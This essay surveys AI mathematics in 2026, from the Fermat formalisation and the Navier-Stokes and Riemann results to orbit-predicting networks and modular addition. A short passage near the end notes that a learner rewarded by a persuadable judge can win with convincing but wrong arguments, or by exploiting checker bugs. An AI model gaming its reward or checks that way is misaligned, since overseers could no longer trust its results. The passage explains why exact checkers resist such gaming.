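The usual method, expert iteration, trains a prover on its own correct proofs of a fixed set of problems. It stalls when the prover can't solve the remaining problems, because there are no new proofs to train on. On LeanWorkbook, a collection of competition-style problems that a machine had translated into Lean, expert iteration had solved 13.1%, and STP, which also writes its own problems, solved 28.5%. This is good evidence that writing its own problems helps a prover solve more of the human ones, but not that a prover can begin without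 human problems. STP started from a language model already trained on human text and proofs, and its first conjectures were variations on theorems that people had supplied. Even with this help, it solved only 8 of 644 problems in a benchmark from a university competition, with 3,200 attempts at each.

### Fermat's Last Theorem had a proof to follow

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a formal version in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that it has about 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. During the run, people wrote no mathematics or Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem.

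But the main ideas were already in print. The proof starts from a supposed counterexample, which is used to build the Frey curve, an elliptic curve (a type of cubic equation) with very unusual properties. Wiles's argument, completed with Richard Taylor, shows that this curve corresponds to a modular form, a kind of highly symmetric function. Barry Mazur's theorem rules out an awkward special case, and Kenneth Ribet's theorem then leads to a modular form of a type that does not exist. Claude's proof has all of these steps. It follows a 1990s account by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, and 106 of its files are adapted from two earlier human formalisation projects.

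Anthropic also published excerpts from Claude's reasoning, which show that Claude used the literature even when it could not recall it exactly. On the fifth day, while checking a step of the Taylor–Wiles argument, Claude recalled that the prime 5 needs special care there but not why. It went through half-remembered lemmas until it found the reason, a quantity that is zero for larger primes but not for 5, and then worked out that this would cause no problem in this case. A prover that had read nothing about the subject would first have had to discover that the difficulty existed.

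Claude had to fill in every step that the published proof leaves out, so it did more than copy. When the standard route to one step in Mazur's theorem failed, it found an algebraic one. Agents checked one another's statements before starting on the proofs and caught several false ones. A human reviewer's remark prompted Claude to reread the finished part on Mazur's theorem, and it found that it had followed a 1977 argument rather than the 1978 one it believed people usually cite.

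People also organised the work. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. Anthropic reports that the effort succeeded after it switched to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of which theorems depend on which, so that many agents can choose tasks without duplicating work. It also keeps a plain-language description of each theorem so that agents can find and reuse existing theorems. Peng, who also works at Anthropic, occasionally told the agents what to prioritise, for example to finish Mazur's theorem soon.

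Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year grant of £1 million to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that the run would have cost about $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model. It also reports that Buzzard regards the result as a major advance in formalisation but says that it "adds nothing" to the mathematics. The result is therefore strong evidence that a machine can turn a long human proof into a formal one, but it provides little evidence about whether a machine could have found Wiles's argument.

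### Navier–Stokes had a strategy

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In modern notation they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu = f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a singularity or blowup. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that without an outside force the motion always stays smooth, either in infinite space or in a space that repeats like wallpaper. C and D say that the motion can break down in those two settings, and they allow a smooth outside force.

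The force makes C and D easier to attack, because one can choose the motion first. Any velocity that blows up satisfies the equation if f is defined as the result of putting that velocity into the left side, but f will normally blow up as well. A solution therefore needs a motion in which the terms on the left become enormous but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a way to do this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combine infinitely many layers of fluid motion, each free of singularities, into a flow that has one. By 2023 they had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Their force was too rough for the prize problem, so the remaining step was to make it smooth. Quanta reports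 that both AI-assisted efforts of 2026 relied heavily on their work.

One of these was a private collaboration between Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who used models from several companies, including OpenAI. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force.

OpenAI describes the other effort in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, along with some easier questions. For Navier–Stokes, they suggested A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes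 and gave them the Euler solution. They also replaced the model with a further-trained version partway through, and used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 had a proof of C and D. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. The agents working on Navier–Stokes had exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens, the short units of text that language models produce. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the cost of this part at $6–10 million, based on the price of OpenAI's best public model.

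OpenAI does not report that its staff contributed any mathematical step, but they chose the problem, divided it into variants, noticed which line of attack was going well and decided when to share ideas. Research supervisors do this work, and it can determine whether a project succeeds. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, so they had access to decades of published work on fluids.

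### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI also benefited from his and Alpöge's unpublished work. According to Scientific American, he alleges that OpenAI already had a team on the problem but turned to the often-ignored version with an outside force only after hearing about the pair's progress. He and Alpöge had been using OpenAI's tools. He told NPR that there was much circumstantial evidence that "they" knew more than they admitted, and that "they" could mean the agents, not necessarily a person.

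OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It says it contacted them on 6 September, after finishing its own proof, to offer a joint announcement, because the rumour had led it to believe that they had also solved Navier–Stokes. It recognises their priority on the Euler equations with a force. It also says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

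The two sides also disagree about the conversations that followed. Buckmaster alleges that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their papers and Lean code shortly before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI's conduct forced them to do so earlier than they had planned.

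The mathematics does not settle whether the pair's work was copied. Scientific American reports that, according to Bubeck, OpenAI's model solved the Euler problem in a totally different way, but its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. That similarity would be strong evidence of copying if the method had existed only in their drafts, but both sides could have found the underlying strategy in the papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The use of an outside force doesn't prove much either, because statements C and D mention one, and a system told to try all four statements would come across it.

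The timing matters more, and the accounts partly agree on it. OpenAI says the rumour prompted its effort. Even a rumour containing no mathematics is useful, because it suggests that a famous problem is within reach and worth millions of dollars of computing. An independent reviewer would have to examine the prompts, the agents' messages and the training data to find out whether anything more specific reached OpenAI. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts, but these would not reveal what was in the training data.

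Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the broader issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. The same issue makes it harder to study how much these systems owe to people, because if a model's users may be contributing to its training, nobody outside the company can fully list what people gave it.

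### The Riemann Hypothesis had a mathematician to choose the approach

The Riemann Hypothesis is a conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. It is the claim that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input at which the function equals zero has real part ½. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, rather than asking Claude to prove the hypothesis from scratch.

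His model was a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a part of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. The task there is to bound the number of solutions an equation has in a finite number system. Stepanov built a polynomial that has each solution as a zero many times over, as (x − 2)³ has 2 as a zero three times over. A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions, so if each solution counts m times, there are at most d/m solutions. One shows that a zero is repeated by differentiating. For example, (x − 2)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at x = 2.

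Whole numbers cannot be differentiated in this way, so the proof does not carry over. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations known as theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested a length of √X, where X is a quantity in the argument. Alpöge's list of steps runs through October and ends on 16 November with the generalised form of the hypothesis. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admits he has not yet mastered some of the mathematics in the parts Claude worked out.

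The Lean check confirmed the proof, but it cannot show who thought of which step. The main evidence for that is Alpöge's own four-page note. He is an expert with no obvious reason to understate his own part, but he works for the company that makes Claude, and his summary of Claude's parts relies on machine-written text. By his account, a person had the decisive idea of imitating Stepanov, and Claude contributed much of what made it work.

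Claude had already found a new result about the zeta function in August, while working on a request to resolve the hypothesis. Anthropic presents the result as an example of AI taking mathematicians' ideas further, and two of its mathematicians examined how it related to earlier research.

### Hundreds of results from single prompts

Navier–Stokes and Riemann involved a lot of human attention. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is the best evidence so far that a model can manage with much less. The company published 722 manuscripts by the same internal model, in 372 families of related results. According to The Indian Express, almost every manuscript came from one agent answering one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful consumer service.

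The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that two of the most striking results did not follow the standard procedure. One narrows down where the zeta function can be zero, and the other proves a case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. People also edited the write-up of the zeta result to make it more readable.

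OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. These figures don't establish a success rate of about 9% (372 out of 4,000), because one family may answer several problems and some results are only progress towards a solution. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems. Some of the published results without a Lean proof may also be wrong, as OpenAI acknowledges.

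The company also did not release the prompts, which is a serious gap because a single prompt can contain anything from the bare problem to a detailed plan for solving it. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland recommends treating the single-agent claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

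Even with a bare prompt, the model would not be working alone, because in training it learned from other people's progress on the same problems. One of OpenAI's earlier results concerned soficity, roughly whether finite structures can approximate every infinite group. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two recent human papers had already made progress on the problem. He says that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit these ideas in their paper, but the company's initial press release did not mention them. Announcements are therefore a poor guide to how much a result owes to people, and it takes a specialist to identify the earlier work it relies on.

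Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, claims to have produced larger formalisations than that of Fermat's Last Theorem. The titles in its *Notes from the frontier* (2026) include the Weil conjectures, Faltings' theorem, the classification of finite simple groups (which Axiom calls the longest proof in history) and the Stacks Project (a huge online reference work on algebraic geometry). If these claims are right, they extend what Claude did with Fermat's Last Theorem to much more of the literature. Axiom's formalisations also depend on that literature, as Claude's did, and Axiom describes its Stacks library as built on decades of human scholarship.

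### Do the systems need human mathematics?

All of the leading systems depend on human mathematical work. Among the provers in the table, AlphaGeometry depends on it least, since it learned from no human proofs, but it works in one small field and uses an engine that people wrote. No published experiment shows how the models behind the 2026 results would perform without human mathematics in their training.

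That experiment would be hard to run. A company can leave Mathlib out of a prover's training fairly easily, but a large language model learns mathematics from the same text it uses to learn language, programming and planning. Definitions and arguments are scattered throughout that text. A model trained without it would be worse at many things besides mathematics, so if the model failed to prove a theorem, researchers could not tell which part of the text it had needed. It would be more practical to train a model only on text from before a certain year and test it on theorems that people proved later. This would measure how far a model can get beyond the mathematics it has read, but not whether it could discover mathematics without having read any.

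The success of these systems also does not show that they need human mathematics. Their developers used it because it was available and it worked, and a company trying to solve a famous problem has little reason to make the task harder. In Go, programs turned out not to need human games to reach champion level. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first trained on human games. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone and, after three days of training, beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

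Mathematics may not go the same way, because a prover without human problems has to choose its own, and the small learners that tried this soon began generating pointless statements. Human mathematics may therefore help more by showing what is worth proving than by supplying proofs. AlphaProof's training fits this view, since most of its 80 million statements came without proofs. STP's training does too, since a modest number of human problems was enough for it to start generating new ones. But both systems had also learned from human proofs, so neither shows how much each kind of help contributed.

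People still have to supply any particular question they want answered. A learner that started with axioms and no human texts might eventually prove theorems just as deep, but nothing would lead it to the zeta function in particular, and people would have to work out what its theorems were about.

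## Would a general learner need to devise formal laws and proofs at all?

The provers described so far learned to prove theorems because people trained them to. A general learner is trained only to predict what comes next or to earn rewards. It might still arrive at laws, meaning short exact rules that cover many cases, because laws make prediction easier. It might also arrive at proofs, because only a proof can settle certain questions. Researchers have tested the idea about laws mainly in physics, where they can generate data from a known law and then look for that law in the trained network.

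### A network that predicts orbits

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force,

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers tides, comets and falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits makes the same step from Kepler to Newton.

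The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded positions at intervals of a week or six months. A transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 109 million adjustable numbers learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones, without being given masses, velocities or forces. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean perfect prediction.

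Vafa and colleagues used an "inductive bias probe" to find out what the network had learned besides prediction. Someone who knows Newton's mechanics can learn a new physical quantity from a few examples, because it can only depend on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers therefore trained the network further on 100 tiny data sets. In each set, the right answer was a simple function of those quantities. They then compared the network's answers for new orbits with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the quantities directly. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

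They also trained it to output the force. Its force predictions for our solar system were poor, even after it had seen the true force at 1% of the points. They then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions, searching for a formula that fit them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

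Part of this failure was unavoidable, because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which hardly affects its orbit and so can't be inferred from the positions. Vafa and colleagues largely avoided this problem in another version, with two bodies of similar mass that noticeably move each other. The formula they got was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least shrinks with distance but is not Newton's law.

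Experiments by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello suggest a reason. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal moves. When they trained such a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves. Predicting legal moves doesn't require distinguishing between boards that allow the same moves. Similarly, predicting an orbit doesn't require anything that works as a force.

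### Was the law missing or hidden?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that the extra training destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and fitted only a weighted sum of its internal activations to the true force. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, this readout had a correlation of 0.91 with the force, compared with 0.45 for a similar readout from the raw positions and 0.05 for the network with extra training. Internò and colleagues attribute the damage to the small data set used for the extra training, in which every star had the same mass. Training on it weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance.

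This is a serious objection to the claim that the network had learned nothing about force, but it doesn't show that the network had learned Newton's law. The readout's average error was about 25%, and the formula extracted from it is 1/r² plus a leftover term. The readout shows only that someone can calculate the force approximately from the activations, and the network may not use that information to predict anything. Internò and colleagues could fit the readout only because they already knew what a force is.

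They found that extra training can also mislead in the other direction. Their networks predicted a simulated supernova badly, and readouts from the unchanged networks showed almost no trace of the gas's internal energy. After full retraining, the correlation with that energy rose to 0.71, so a researcher who looked only at the retrained network would have wrongly concluded that the original had encoded it. On a simulation of turbulent gas that the networks predicted better, the readout led to a formula for internal energy of 1.48 times the pressure, close to the true value of 1.5 times.

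### Changing what the network can see

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, like a word. These symbols don't show that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501, so the network has to learn this from the data. Liu and colleagues found that the network had learned it only roughly, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force. They therefore gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

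When a network used its own predictions as input, small errors accumulated until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed this, because the network learned to continue correctly from slightly wrong positions.

The most interesting change was to the number of past positions the network could use. With 100, its activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the results reversed, and the force reached 0.999. A standard approximation in mechanics shows why:

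next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Two positions determine everything on the right-hand side except the acceleration, so a network given only two positions has to work out something equivalent to the force. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

The ellipse-fitting network also predicted better over long stretches, because noise in single positions matters less when the network can use many of them. Training for accurate prediction therefore favoured Kepler's description over Newton's. Liu and colleagues got Newton's by restricting the input to two positions, a number they chose because they knew Newton's law needs no more. Their setting was also simpler than the original experiment, since the sun always had the same mass and sat at the origin. With stars of unknown mass, as in the original experiment,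 two positions would not be enough to determine how strongly the star pulls.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the intervals and added physical knowledge in other ways. During training, some networks also had to output angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Others used positions relative to the star, and some of these had an extra component for the geometry between pairs of bodies. The table gives averages over three training runs, and lower is better in both columns.

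| Network | Position error (squared astronomical units) | Drift in angular momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Plain, with training on angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Relative positions and pairwise geometry | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The plain network's figure is uncertain because its three runs differed greatly. But the network that predicted positions most accurately conserved angular momentum less well than the one with only relative positions, so more accurate prediction did not always mean better conservation. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) similarly reports that, in a different type of network, guidance from a learned conserved quantity did not guarantee that the generated motion conserved energy.

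Christou and colleagues also tested whether their networks could learn the direction of the force from 25 labelled points per orbit. In a single training run, the plain network scored 0.337 and the best of nine designs scored 0.544, where 1 means perfect agreement. Even the best result is not accurate enough to reconstruct the law of gravity.

Video models have produced a more favourable result. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six of them to predict how a hanging object swings when an earthquake shakes its support. They rewarded only agreement with the training videos, not with an equation. At least five of the six models reproduced each aspect of the motion tested, and one, Wan, also handled new shaking patterns, objects and scenes. A model can therefore follow a law well beyond its examples. But it still outputs a video, so anyone who wants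 the equation of motion has to get it some other way.

### Systems that write equations

Some programs output the equation itself. Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) tested the best-known, AI Feynman, on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It recovered all 100, while the best earlier public software recovered 71. AI Feynman combines a neural network with techniques that exploit common features of physical formulas. For example, if moving two objects by the same amount doesn't change the result, only the distance between them matters, so the program can replace two variables with one.

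AI Feynman received tables of numbers in which people had already chosen the relevant quantities, which is a large part of the work of finding a law. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025), which applies the program to the Moon's motion, describes dependence on expert preparation, especially the choice of coordinates, as a continuing limitation of such methods. The system in Xia and Zhang's *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) searches in stages instead of looking for the whole formula at once, and gets from Kepler's third law to universal gravitation that way.

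AI-Newton (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) builds more of its own concepts. Its data, which included measurement errors, came from 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes. It started with positions and time and defined velocity as the rate of change of position. It defined a ball's mass by hanging the ball from a particular spring and measuring how far the spring stretched. After up to 1,200 attempts at analysis, it had on average about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law and the conservation of energy.

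AI-Newton reached the conservation of energy by repairing a law that had failed. Total kinetic energy (energy of motion) is the same before and after an elastic collision, but it changes when a spring is attached. AI-Newton searched for a simple term that would make the total constant again and found the energy stored in the spring. Gravity required further terms. Because each term became a named concept, the program could reuse it in harder experiments.

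Fang and colleagues describe the system as having no prior physical knowledge, which is true only in a narrow sense. People gave it the types of object, the coordinates, a formal language with algebra and differentiation, and the rules for turning a conserved quantity into a concept. They also supplied experiments that isolate one effect at a time. A ball on a spring is well suited to discovering mass, but a learner watching a river or a street would first have to think of setting up such an experiment.

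Large language models can write down laws too. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests them in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics. In one of these worlds, gravity weakens with distance as 1/r instead of 1/r². Given 16 rounds of experiments there, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the correct form of the law as a Python function and explained it in words as two-dimensional gravity. But it had read about such fields in human texts, so the result shows that it can recognise a known type of law in new data, not that it would have invented the language of forces.

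### Addition on a circle

In some tasks, a network with no special preparation finds an exact rule. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Their version used 113 numbers, which gives 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on some of them. For a while it got only these right, but later in training it became accurate on the others too, a delayed improvement called grokking.

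Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method by examining its weights and activations. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so nine is 270° and five is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or two o'clock.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps. For inputs a and b, the network first computes the cosine and sine of ωa and ωb, where ω is a fixed multiple of 360°/113. It then combines them with a standard identity:

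cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)·cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)·sin(ωb)

There is a matching identity for the sine. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score of cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. For the smallest ω, the correct sum scores 1 and the neighbouring wrong answers score 0.998. The network widens this small margin by adding up the scores for several values of ω.

The network learned its rule without being given any trigonometry, but it could output only scores for the 113 answers, not a statement of the rule. People who already knew the trigonometric identities recognised them in its activations and confirmed the explanation by removing parts of the computation and seeing what failed. If the rule had depended on mathematics that nobody knew, they might have found only unexplained regularities.

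### When does prediction lead to a law that someone can state?

The orbit and addition experiments differ in how well a network can predict without learning the law. In modular addition, a memorised table is useless for sums that are not in it, while the rule about angles covers all of them. For orbits, an ellipse predicts a planet's position at least as well as a force does. A learner is therefore likely to find a law if the law is the easiest way to predict and the learner's inputs make the relevant quantities accessible. If some other description predicts equally well, nothing in the training favours the more general one. Varied tasks might favour it, because ellipses would not help a learner predict pendulums or falling stones. None of the orbit experiments tested this.

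Stating the law is a separate step from learning it. AI Feynman and AI-Newton state laws because people designed them to output formulas, and language models do so because they learn from the large amount people have written about physics. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only implicit knowledge and that the researcher must know what to look for. A learner that works alone doesn't need to state laws as long as its predictions are good. Stating them would help if it had to pass on its knowledge, combine it with other knowledge or check it, and checking has unusual requirements in mathematics.

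### Long arguments and small errors

Suppose each step in a learner's reasoning has a 99.9% chance of being correct. If errors are independent, a 100-step argument is entirely correct about 90% of the time. For 10,000 steps, the probability is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%. In mathematics, one wrong step can invalidate everything after it, so a learner with this error rate would almost never get a long proof right. To have a 90% chance of getting all 17 million lines of the Riemann Hypothesis proof right without checking, a learner would need an error rate of about one in 160 million lines.

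Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used a calculation of this kind in 2023 to argue against language models in general. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that an error, once made, stays in the argument. People make far more than one mistake in a thousand steps and still write long proofs, because they reread, test examples and notice when a result looks wrong. Similarly, on a small scale, the predictions of Liu and colleagues' orbit networks stopped drifting once the networks had learned to recover from small errors.

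If a reviewer catches 99% of wrong steps and sends each one back until it passes, the error rate per accepted step falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. The chance that all 10,000 steps are correct then rises from 0.005% to about 90%. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the chance is about 0.7%. The benefit depends heavily on the quality of the review, and a learner that reviews its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

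An exact checker catches every invalid step, so a proof that passes is correct however long it is. A learner that gets half its steps wrong can still build a valid proof of 10,000 steps, in about two attempts per step, if it can find a valid next step each time. This is the best argument that a learner would eventually need something like formal proof, but it applies to long arguments in which small errors are fatal, which excludes most everyday reasoning.

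### What examples cannot settle

A perfect record of correct predictions cannot prove a claim about infinitely many cases. In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya conjectured that, for any limit of 2 or more, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 up to that limit have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors. For example, 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three, and 10 = 2 × 5 has two. Up to 8, five numbers have an odd number of prime factors (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8) and three have an even number (1, 4 and 6). Up to 10, the count is five to five.

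The conjecture holds for every limit up to 906,150,256 but fails at 906,150,257. A learner that had checked every earlier case would have found more than 900 million confirmations and no exceptions. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case fails, after n successes in a row, as 1/(n + 2). Just before the counterexample, that estimate would have been about one in 906 million.

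Mathematicians learned from a proof that Pólya's conjecture was false before they had a counterexample. Brian Haselgrove showed in 1958 that one must exist, R. Sherman Lehman found one in 1960, and Minoru Tanaka identified the smallest in 1980. Pólya's conjecture, if true, would have implied the Riemann Hypothesis. Even without a proof, computers confirmed the Riemann Hypothesis for trillions of zeros of the zeta function. But as IBTimes UK points out, a proof must account for all of the relevant zeros, and no collection of examples does that.

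A learner that only has to predict can do without proofs. If it never meets numbers above 900 million, it can rely on Pólya's conjecture, even though the conjecture fails for some larger numbers. The modular-addition network doesn't need a proof either, since anyone can test all 12,769 sums. A proof is needed to establish that a statement holds in infinitely many cases, and a learner may have no reason to look for one unless people ask for it or reward it.

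### A source of reward that cannot be persuaded

A checker is also useful during training. If people or a language model judge a learner's arguments, training rewards any argument that convinces the judge, including wrong ones that look right. These become harder to spot as the learner gets better at writing. Persuasive writing has no effect on the kernel of a proof assistant, which only tests whether each step fits the rules. Hindustan Times contrasts "fuzzy and statistical" AI models with Lean's literal checker. Because Lean checked its proofs, AlphaProof could practise without a person reading them.

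The protection covers only the step from the formal statement to the proof. A learner might still earn reward by exploiting a bug in the checker or a badly written statement. The kernel also gives no credit for a promising attempt, so a learner that never finishes a proof gets no reward. A judge who reads ordinary mathematics can at least credit a good main idea.

People supplied a checker to every prover in this field, but a general learner would also have to make its own. It would need some reason to stick to fixed rules even when breaking them produced more results, and it is hard to see how prediction alone would provide that reason.

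### Proofs in ordinary language

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its language model had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both models solved five of the six problems, for 35 of 42 points, working in natural language within the contestants' time limits and without a proof assistant. Olympiad markers graded Google DeepMind's solutions, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. A year earlier, AlphaProof, which worked in Lean, had taken up to three days on some problems.

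A learner therefore does not need a formal language to write correct proofs of difficult statements. This is consistent with the error calculation, because Olympiad solutions are only a few pages long. If a proof has 100 steps and each step is 99.9% reliable, most attempts succeed even without repairs, and these systems could also compare several attempts before answering.

The results of autumn 2026 show that the approach works on far more than competition problems. OpenAI's agents had their Navier–Stokes proof before they had its Lean version, and some of the company's 722 manuscripts have no Lean proof, so the search did not require every step to be formally checked. The formal proofs that did exist served mainly to give other people confidence in the results, rather than to find them.

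That confidence matters a lot when an argument is long. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without AI and shared it with colleagues months before Levent Alpöge announced his own proof. Mathematicians were still working through Masullo's draft after programs had finished checking Alpöge's far longer proof.

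The natural-language systems are also weak evidence of what a learner could do without human help. Over more than 2,000 years, mathematicians developed conventions for what counts as a proof, and language models learn these conventions from mathematical text. The systems therefore rely on the human idea of a proof even though they don't use Lean. A learner that had never encountered that idea would have to invent both a standard of proof and a way of enforcing it.

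### Would a machine's formalism resemble ours?

If a learner did devise its own formal system, it might be equivalent to one we already have. Any two sound and complete systems for propositional logic prove the same formulas, however different their axioms look. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently defined what a mechanical procedure can calculate. Church used functions and Turing used an imaginary machine with a tape, but their definitions turned out to cover exactly the same calculations. A learner that tried to define calculation might well reach an equivalent definition. Still, Church and Turing were working on the same problem, posed by the same mathematical community, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a person and a machine would be.

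Neural networks provide some evidence of convergence too. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds that a model which generates images of the answers adds with trigonometric identities, as the network of Nanda and colleagues does, even though the two have very different tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis from modular addition to other operations, such as combining rearrangements of objects. It finds that networks use a common family of methods, but which of these methods a network uses varies between training runs.

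*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, despite their differences, the networks share a single method at a more abstract level. It also describes earlier findings that make this controversial, namely that some types of network use many more values of ω than others and that changing the training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms. Whether these networks converge therefore depends on how much detail one ignores. Whether formal systems converge depends on this too, but people who have to read a formal system cannot ignore its details.

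AI-Newton is a small example of both tendencies. It made its discoveries in different orders across ten runs. It sometimes defined mass by how far a ball stretches a spring, which corresponds to gravitational mass, and sometimes by how fast the ball oscillates on a spring, which corresponds to inertial mass. It found that the two gave the same number and kept only one. It also found Newton's second law and the conservation of energy, though with a factor of 2 that physicists put elsewhere, which is harmless once someone has noticed it.

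The orbit networks are the better argument that machine mathematics might diverge from human mathematics. When Liu and colleagues changed only how much of the past their network could use, its internal description of the same motion changed from forces to ellipses. Human mathematics developed under tight limits on memory and reading speed, which favor short statements and reusable definitions. A machine that can keep millions of lines available has less need to be brief, and it might never introduce a concept that people find indispensable.

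A learner's experience could also matter. The mathematician Michael Atiyah imagined an intelligent jellyfish alone in the deep ocean, with nothing to count and only motion, temperature and pressure to sense. He doubted that it would develop the concept of whole numbers. A learner trained on video or fluid flow might be in a similar position.

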